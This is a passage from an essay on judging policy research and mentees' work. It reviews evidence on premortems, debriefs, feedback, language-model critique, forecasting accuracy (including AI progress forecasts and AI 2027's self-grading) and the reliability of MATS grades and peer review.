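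Klein supported the exercise with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, compared this claim with the original study and found that the researchers had only counted reasons, without assessing whether they were good. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might happen. A mentee who thinks of 13 ways her law could fail instead of ten would match this result even if the extra three were implausible.

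A less famous experiment, reported in *Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992), did look at quality. In it, 64 people with an average of 20 years in business wrote plans for two small companies. For one company they looked ahead, and for the other they imagined that the events had already happened and looked back. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking ahead. Two retired planning executives rated the plans on 18 questions and found no significant difference on any. Individual statements were no better either. The abstract nevertheless says that the backward-looking plans rated higher overall, apparently because they had more total points, which rise with the number of statements.

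The participants in that experiment looked back on success, while a premortem starts from failure. The two executives also agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.35), so they could have missed a small improvement. Two experiments that Collins describes come closer to Klein's version. In one, Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident to begin with, and the study could not show whether they were.

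The other experiment provides the best evidence for premortems. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams, which spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Some teams did a premortem and others brainstormed. The premortem teams found more risks that a panel rated as both creative and plausible. The plan came from a historical case, so the panel knew what had actually gone wrong, and the premortem teams were better at anticipating it. Each team had four to six people, so there were only about 20 teams, all working on the same case. Still, a mentor could borrow the design by choosing an old reporting law with documented problems and asking fellows to hold a premortem on it.

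People who find a risk may still not act on it. Gandhi (2021) ran three large experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total, on tasks such as predicting basketball playoffs and reaching a health goal. Compared with imagining success, a premortem reduced overconfidence but increased bias in how people explained their results. It made no difference to whether they acted to improve those results. After the mentee lists her reasons for failure, her mentor should therefore ask which sentences in the memo she will change.

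### Debriefs and feedback

Of these methods, debriefs have the strongest evidence. In a debrief, people discuss what went well or badly in a task they have just finished and what to do next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. That would move an average performer above about three quarters of the people who had no debrief. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found a benefit of 0.79 standard deviations.

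Those effects are large, but much of this research comes from medical, military and aviation training. A team that treats a simulated patient learns within minutes whether the patient survived and can try again the same day, so the debrief helps the team explain a result it already has. A mentee who debriefs her memo in August has no result yet, so she and her mentor could draw the wrong lessons even from a thoughtful conversation.

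A new researcher can see the results of some smaller tasks, such as meeting a legislator's aide, presenting at a work-in-progress session, or asking two lawyers to apply a definition she has drafted. After meeting the aide, she and her mentor can spend 20 minutes discussing what she expected, what happened, why the two differed and what she will do next time. If the aide stopped listening when the researcher reached the statistics, she can rearrange the talk and try it on another aide the next week.

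Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effects from studies of feedback on tasks that ranged from memory tests to physical exercises. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Kluger and DeNisi think that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the person. For example, a mentee who is told "You tend to be naive about agencies" may brood about it instead of fixing a specific mistake, such as overlooking that the agency's budget has no money for engineers.

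The researchers discovered the harmful interventions because they could score the task. A mentor who comments on a policy memo has no such score, and if his comments make the next draft worse, he may well think it has improved because it now sounds more like him. To check whether the new draft is clearer, he can give both drafts to a reader who hasn't seen either, without saying which came first, and ask what each one recommends, why, and what would show it to be wrong. This doesn't test whether the recommendation is any better.

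### Language models as critics

A language model can criticise a draft in a minute, and can do so repeatedly. The largest randomised trial of such criticism was run at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, built a system that read reviewers' comments on submitted papers and pointed out any that were vague, unprofessional or based on a misunderstanding of the paper. It sent optional feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews.

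Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. Revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the reviewer had been selected to receive feedback.

The trial shows that expert reviewers will accept a model's criticism and write more specifically as a result. It doesn't show that they became better at judging papers, which would be more like a mentee making a sounder recommendation. The reviewers also got feedback on a familiar kind of text, and they had the paper to check it against. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current one would probably catch more.

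Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial on policy memos. A fellowship could run one by giving a random half of its fellows a model's comments on their drafts. A lawyer and a former official, without knowing who had received comments, could then count the wrong citations, unclear definitions and unanswered objections in every final version. They could finish within a week, but their counts wouldn't show whether the memos recommended good policies.

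Until there is such a trial, a mentee has reason to use models for the tedious parts of a review, such as comparing each citation with its source. She should look for flaws herself before she reads the model's review, or she won't learn to find them. She should also check each objection before acting on it. If a model lists 20 problems and only six are real, a mentee who fixes all 20 could end up with a worse memo.

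### The flaws that nobody finds

Two critics who work separately can help a mentor estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Say that one critic finds nine flaws, the other finds six, and three appear on both lists. The second critic found three of the first critic's nine, so he seems to catch about a third of what there is to find. His six are then about a third of the total:

total flaws ≈ (9 × 6) / 3 = 18

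Together they have found 12 flaws, which leaves about six undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If each critic independently finds a third of the flaws, three critics should find about 70% of them, and six about 91%.

The estimate of remaining flaws is usually too low because some flaws are much easier to see than others. Both critics will notice a wrong date on page one, which increases the overlap between their findings and lowers the estimate. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither critic could have noticed.

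The main limit of critique is that it can't catch a false premise that the author and all her critics believe. Competent critics can find a factual error by opening the source, a gap in the argument by following it step by step, and an ignored objection if one of them knows the other side. In each case, they can check the memo against something other than the author's beliefs, but nothing prompts them to check a premise they all share. For example, the memo, the critiques and the record of changes might all rest on the assumption that a company knows when it has had a serious incident. If companies often fail to notice, a reporting duty will miss those incidents however well the author defines them, and adding critics who share the assumption won't help. A language model may not help either if most of its training documents contain the same assumption.

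Critics from other fields are more likely to question the premise. Someone who has run incident reporting in a hospital might ask right away how staff would know that anything went wrong. The mentor can also ask the mentee to list the claims the memo depends on that no critic challenged, and to say what she would expect to see if each were false. To test the claim that companies notice their own incidents, she could count how many past security breaches companies discovered themselves and how many they first heard about from outsiders. If outsiders discovered most of them, she has found a flaw that all her critics missed.

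## Forecasts that were later checked

Critics judge a memo by what they already know. To find out whether its predictions were right, somebody has to record them and check them later. Several researchers have done this for large collections of forecasts, including some by professional forecasters. Most of these researchers did not assign expertise or experience at random, so their records can show whether these correlate with accuracy, but not what made a forecaster accurate. Even a correlation would help a mentee decide how far to trust a mentor who has been right before.

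### Political experts and Canadian analysts

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which Kahneman and Klein cited as evidence against long-term forecasting, ran for almost 20 years before he published it as a book in 2005. Collins summarises the method in *Expert Political judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. For each question, they spread ten points over three possible outcomes. For example, they might forecast whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

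The experts barely did better than someone who assigned equal probabilities to the three possible outcomes. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, but the more sophisticated statistical models easily beat even the best experts. Experts with more years in the field were no more accurate, nor were those forecasting within their own specialty, and knowing the subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

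Only their style of thinking made a difference. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more. When a result surprised them, foxes moved their estimates 59% as far as probability theory required, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19% as far. If the evidence should lower a forecast from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would stop at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%. Foxes were also less prone to hindsight bias.

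Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later coded what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which a standard formula splits into three parts:

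Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, 0.240, is the score from giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't, and miscalibration is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts were also underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts had been overconfident. When the analysts gave an event a 75% chance, they could have given it about 90%.

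Experience seemed to help too. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had a 95% chance of having assigned the first a higher probability, compared with 91% for junior analysts. But only seven of the 15 analysts were senior, and weak analysts may leave before they reach that rank, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone learned from experience.

Differences in the questions probably explain part of the contrast with Tetlock. Tetlock chose the questions for his experts, while the analysts forecast whatever their reports needed, mostly within about a year. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Most countries don't start a war in any given six months, so that forecast was likely to score well. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up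 by the same researchers on 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' accuracy. The analysts were just as accurate on the key judgments at the top of their reports. But important questions can still be easy, and a better test would be to compare the analysts' forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", on the same questions.

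Mandel and Barnes instead favour accountability as the explanation. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously and in bulk. An analyst had to defend each forecast to a manager and usually consulted colleagues and other officials while drafting it, so the published forecast was closer to a team's work than to one person's opinion. If they are right, that is good news for fellowships, which can copy the reviewing even if they can't copy the analysts' sources.

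The researchers also had to leave out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, which were too vague for anyone to determine whether they had come true. Giving these partial credit would raise the average score only to 0.090, so vagueness doesn't explain the contrast with Tetlock's results. Another 15% of the analysts' judgments were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", and nobody scored them. This omission is more serious for a mentee, because her main claim, that serious incidents will become rarer if the legislature passes her law, is also conditional.

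Skill on unconditional forecasts does persist, as the superforecasters' second-year scores suggested. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over two years among 743 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. Someone with a long record of accurate forecasts on varied questions is therefore likely to do well on new questions, at least if they are similar to the old ones.

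### How forecasts about AI turned out

AI has been harder to forecast, and experts and superforecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

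Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

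| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-level performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and they were less wrong. A better understanding of AI might explain this, but general optimism about technology could also explain it, because the experts expected faster progress on the climate questions too and were further off there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters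 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

The most accurate forecasters on these short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of human extinction than the least accurate, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy on these questions therefore did not help settle how large that risk is, and a learner cannot infer a mentor's views about catastrophe from an excellent short-run record.

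The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts from AI scientists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others since 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

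A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still wrong, but these details make the result weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would solve between two and eight in a set of 15 about 95% of the time. Most of the survey's other questions resolve at the end of 2026 or later, so the panel's overall accuracy is still unknown.

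Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. They expected AI to advance quickly, and many were early in their careers, so they resemble mentees more than LEAP's experts do. Their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

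If a mentee had read that experts underestimate AI and raised every forecast by a few points, her revenue forecasts would have improved, but her forecasts of public opinion, which matters more to a legislator, would have gotten worse. The survey is also little help in choosing between schools of thought, because people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

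### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

The scenario *AI 2027* is a useful case because its authors publicly graded themselves. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when any particular one is unlikely. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80% likely, there is only an 11% chance that all ten are right, so graders have to score the details separately.

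In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measured how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion that June. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue, by contrast, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

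The overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace, but it depended on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep this category from counting for too much, the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

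Depending on this choice, the same 15 results can support dates almost a year apart. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. The date would be May 2027 at 84% and April 2028 at 58%. The authors explained their reasons and published the alternatives, so readers can dispute the choice.

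Claims without numbers were harder to grade. The authors had predicted that the first AI agents would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find many users. They judged that this "seems correct", citing an OpenAI agent whose launch page showed it booking a trip. They marked themselves down for expecting the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, when the real lead was more like zero to two months. They also admitted that one passage described something that was already true when they wrote it.

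Other people might have graded differently. The scenario has companies updating their models "frequently", and a reader gave that claim a B or B-minus because the scenario doesn't define the word. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* wrote that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what its developers intend, until something goes wrong. If so, graders will score the claims about benchmarks but not the claims about safety, which matter most to AI governance.

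The estimate of the starting point can also change. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a trial published after the scenario had persuaded the authors that their early 2025 estimate of how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work was too high. Their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so the measured progress was tiny. A commenter at Second Thoughts, apparently one of the authors, explained that the low score mostly reflected this correction, not slow growth. A time-horizon metric, based on how long a task AI can complete, scored 1.04 against one version of the authors' forecast and 0.66 against the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

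*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), in which the authors graded themselves again that summer, puts the pace at 70% to 90%, with a central figure of 75%. Some of the rise from 65% may come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been a clear miss. The authors had reason to drop predictions whose dates had passed, but as a result the two percentages don't measure the same thing. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, where their prediction was furthest off. They may be right, since AI does seem more prominent than the poll suggests, but people rarely look for a better measure when a prediction comes true.

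A mentee can avoid some of these problems when she writes the forecast by deciding how she will combine several results and asking someone who disagrees with her to grade it. *AI 2027* contains enough detail for an opponent to regrade its predictions, and few other forecasts do.

### The thin record on AI policy

Forecasts of benchmark scores are now fairly common, but a mentee will find little evidence of how well anyone predicts AI laws, export rules or enforcement. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hosts questions on these topics. So did Foretell, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology set up, and its successor, INFER. None of them seems to have published an accuracy record for AI policy alone.

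Forecasting contests usually mix AI policy questions with questions on other subjects. The contest in *FutureEval spring results* had 297 questions. One was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which it was. The others ranged from elections to sport and cryptocurrencies, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how well people forecast AI policy. Questions can also take years to resolve. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of the 111 questions Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had resolved clearly by June 2023.

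The scattered forecasts that people have checked include these:

| Forecast | Forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | It did so in late 2022 |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium (60%) | Median of Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high (30%) | The same | Yes |
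| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy to medium (65%) | The same | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for persuasion to high (40%) | The same | Void, because OpenAI removed the category |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Apparently not |
| The US government starts a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 | *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Still open |

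The export forecast comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which praises Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, and the last row comes from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. On the three OpenAI questions that resolved, the median forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that policy is harder to forecast than benchmarks, and these were about company risk ratings rather than laws. But these forecasts show two problems that benchmark forecasters seldom face. A company can void a question by rewriting its framework, and a government can take the predicted step nearly two years early.

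Records from other fields are somewhat encouraging. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The Canadian study is probably the closest comparison for forecasting whether a legislator will introduce a bill, because its analysts mostly predicted what governments and political groups would do within a year. However, they had specialised in their regions for years, and few people have followed AI legislation for that long.

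### Ten right answers from one belief

Suppose a mentor published ten forecasts in 2022, predicting high scores on several benchmarks, a gold medal in mathematics, large investments and rapid revenue growth. All ten came true. This impressive record may reflect a single correct belief, that AI would improve quickly, since anyone who held that belief in 2022 might have made the same forecasts.

The mentee can work out how much this matters. Say she starts out thinking it equally likely that he is a skilled forecaster and that he is guessing. A skilled forecaster has an 80% chance of being right on any question, and a guesser 50%. If the ten questions were independent, ten right answers would make her 99% sure that he is skilled:

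0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.99

If all ten follow from a single belief, he has passed only one test, and she should be about 62% sure:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Real questions fall somewhere in between. If each pair of a forecaster's scores has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions carry as much information about average accuracy as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions provide about as much information as three independent ones, and 100 questions provide only slightly more. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but there are signs that it is substantial. Epoch AI notes that models' results on its survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters assigned too low a probability to each of the four AI results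 in the table.

Fame adds another bias, because people look up a forecaster's old predictions after some have come true. If 200 people had written five-year scenarios in 2021, the best of them would look impressive today even if all 200 had guessed. This comparison may be unfair to Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay was unusually detailed, but the predictions he and his colleagues made in *AI 2027* are a better test because readers already knew who he was and could follow the misses as well as the hits.

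A forecaster can get most assumptions right and still reach the wrong conclusion. A commenter on the *AI 2027* grades quotes a review of researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of when AI would become transformative. According to the review, Cotra was close on company spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was more like 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the rate she assumed and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had said she was least certain about this number. Counting her correct assumptions would not reveal that her conclusion depended on the wrong one.

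Before relying on her mentor's record, the mentee can ask him for every dated forecast he has made, including the ones he got wrong. She then sorts them by the belief they depend on. If seven of ten needed only rapid AI progress to come true, she counts those seven as roughly one forecast. She compares the rest with predictions that assume no change or extend the trend. She can also check what he did after a miss, since Tetlock's foxes were notable for how much they changed their minds when they were wrong. A mentor who changed his other forecasts after the revenue figures surprised him has given her better evidence than one who explained the surprise away.

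The forecasts most relevant to her memo are those that would be equally hard to make whether AI improves quickly or slowly, such as whether a committee will amend a bill, an agency will meet its deadline, or a company will obey a rule it lobbied against. If her mentor has made 30 such forecasts about different legislatures and agencies and did well, she has good reason to listen when he doubts her timetable. If he has made none, his success at forecasting benchmarks is hardly evidence that he is right about how companies will respond to a reporting requirement.

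## How fellowships and mentors grade work

Few mentors have a record of forecasting what legislatures and agencies do, so a mentee relies mostly on what experienced readers think of her work. Her mentor comments on her drafts, a reviewer may grade her research plan, and she notices whether people in the field want to read the result. These judgments are the most common substitute for feedback from policy outcomes because they are quick and easy to get. A fellowship can test them without waiting for a law to take effect, by checking whether two readers agree on the same piece of work and whether their grades predict how a mentee does later.

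### Plan grades at MATS

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows, nearly all of them in technical AI safety, according to the programme's retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Halfway through, each fellow wrote a research plan that named a danger from AI, explained how research could reduce it and set out a project. Ten alumni graded the plans with a rubric, and the median score was 76 out of 100. At the closing symposium, the audience graded the fellows' ten-minute talks, and the median score was 86.

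MATS used the plan grades to give fellows feedback, to measure its own success and occasionally to help decide who got an extension. But the median grade of 76 could reflect good plans or lenient graders. Mentors' ratings are also hard to interpret. In another cohort, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a fellow's research at 7 or more out of 10 in 94% of cases. A reader objected that people usually give a 7 or an 8 when they feel neutral, but one mentor replied that they had given those scores to people they were excited about.

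Newer data allow the grades to be checked against other measures. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 analyses generated on 10 May, covers applications, mentor ratings, plan grades and publications from several cohorts of fellows, most of whom did technical research. It is unsigned, and a language model appears to have written parts of it. MATS doesn't mention it on its admissions page for the winter 2027 programme and does not seem to have endorsed it publicly. Some of its written conclusions are more optimistic than the tables beside them, so the tables are safer to rely on.

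The analysis uses rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people order the same items. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a fellow's two ranks and there are *n* fellows, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If the graders rank five fellows' plans 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the mentors rank the same fellows 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, the squared differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Both groups put the same fellow last, but the mentors' top two are the graders' third and fourth choices.

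The correlations in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials stand for two versions of the research plan) were about that low or lower:

| Cohort | Fellows | Plan grade and mentor's rating | Plan grade and having published | Plan grade and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72–76 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 98–100 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 86–87 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

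If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.23 means that in about 58% of pairs of fellows, the one with the better plan also had the better mentor rating. With a correlation of 0.06, the figure is 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation with mentors' ratings drops from 0.23 to 0.06, which the analysis describes as a link weakening from cohort to cohort. With so few fellows, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so a drop of that size would happen by chance fairly often. Two of the six correlations with publications are negative and none differs reliably from zero, though the analysis describes them as "generally positive".

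It was too early to judge the last cohort fairly by its publications. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that only 14% of its members had published anything, since they had had about six months to do so. MATS staff wrote in a discussion of the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* that a fellow's impact is hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after the programme. Even that is optimistic for a policy memo, and a mentee who writes for one legislator may never publish anything.

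The correlations with mentors' ratings probably also understate how well graders can judge plans. Everyone in the data had passed a demanding selection process, so the weakest plans, which graders might have spotted easily, were never written. Mentors' ratings were also close together, with the middle half of each cohort within about 1.5 points of each other. Graders and mentors may also have cared about different things, such as whether a project would reduce risk and whether the fellow carried it out well.

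Writing a plan can help a mentee even if her grade is mostly noise, because she has to explain how her memo would change a decision before she spends ten weeks on it.

### One impression, four ratings

MATS mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a fellow who gets 8, 8, 7 and 8 may not have learned four separate things about herself. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* measures the overlap by finding the single score that captures the most variation in the four ratings. That score would capture 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. In four cohorts it captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings.

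The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects judgments that should be separate. A mentor who enjoys a mentee's clear prose may overrate her knowledge of how agencies work. But the ratings would also move together if the fellows who knew more really did better research. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies of employees and still found a general factor after controlling for halo and three other kinds of error. The MATS tables don't show which explanation is right. In them, a second score captured 21–23% of the variation, not the 10–15% given in the text, which leaves more room for distinct judgments than the written conclusions do.

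Ratings also depend on who gives them. In one study of performance ratings, cited in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, the person being rated accounted for only 21–25% of the variance. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability* (2024) reports more encouraging results, with correlations between supervisors' ratings of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and nobody can tell whether a high rating reflects a good fellow or a generous mentor.

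A fellowship could measure the halo effect by having different people rate different qualities of each memo. A lawyer could grade the definitions, a former official whether an agency could run the scheme, and a third reader the clarity. If their grades were much less correlated than the three grades a single mentor gives, the halo effect would probably explain the difference. A mentor working alone can grade one question across all his mentees' memos before starting the next, which makes a memo's strength on one question a little less likely to raise its other scores.

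### A writing test for policy applicants

The figures closest to governance work come from admissions. In the summer 2026 round, 82 policy and governance applicants took a writing test. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* compares their scores with whether any research stream ranked them as someone its mentors wanted. It uses the AUC (area under the curve), the same measure on which the senior Canadian intelligence analysts scored 0.95. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random applicant ranked by at least one stream scored higher on the test than a random applicant ranked by none, counting ties as half. A useless test gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

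The writing test scored 0.533, where 0.5 is chance, with a 95% interval from 0.378 to 0.685. A sample of 82 people is too small to tell whether the test was useless, moderately useful or slightly worse than chance. Ratings of applicants' research skills, based on their application materials, did better at 0.790, and ratings of their analytical communication scored 0.664. The analysis describes those two results as similar, but the gap looks substantial. Streams ranked only 32 of the 423 applicants in that comparison, so neither figure is precise.

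Even an AUC of 1 would show only that test scores matched the mentors' choices, not that the mentors chose the people who would later write the soundest memos. According to the MATS analysis, for example, scores on a programming test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 but were unrelated to how mentors later rated the fellows.

Selection explains at least part of that result. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on the test, compared with 15% of applicants. Once a programme has selected people for a skill, the remaining differences in that skill are small and may no longer predict much. A governance fellowship that picks people for their writing should expect the same, and shouldn't conclude that writing doesn't matter.

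Mentors' ratings are generally hard to predict from applications. The table in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* shows that application details explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, although the text beside it puts all three figures below 25%. Each sample had only 55 to 67 fellows, and fitting a model to so few people tends to exaggerate how much it explains. The project and the match with the mentor presumably account for some of the remaining variation.

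### How often expert reviewers agree

Academic peer review has a much longer record. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. On average, about 34% of the variation in reviewers' ratings reflected differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on, and the rest was disagreement. For accept-or-reject judgments, the average kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two reviewers who each accept half the manuscripts would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement than smaller ones.

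NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted in 2021.

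Reviewers agreed more about which papers to reject. Of the papers that one committee rejected in 2021, the other would have accepted only 15%. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. They also rarely agreed on which papers needed ethics review, a judgment closer to policy. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common.

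Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations measure influence among researchers, and an influential paper can be wrong. Still, a mentor should probably put more weight on a reader's view that a memo is weak than on the same reader's view that it is the best of the year.

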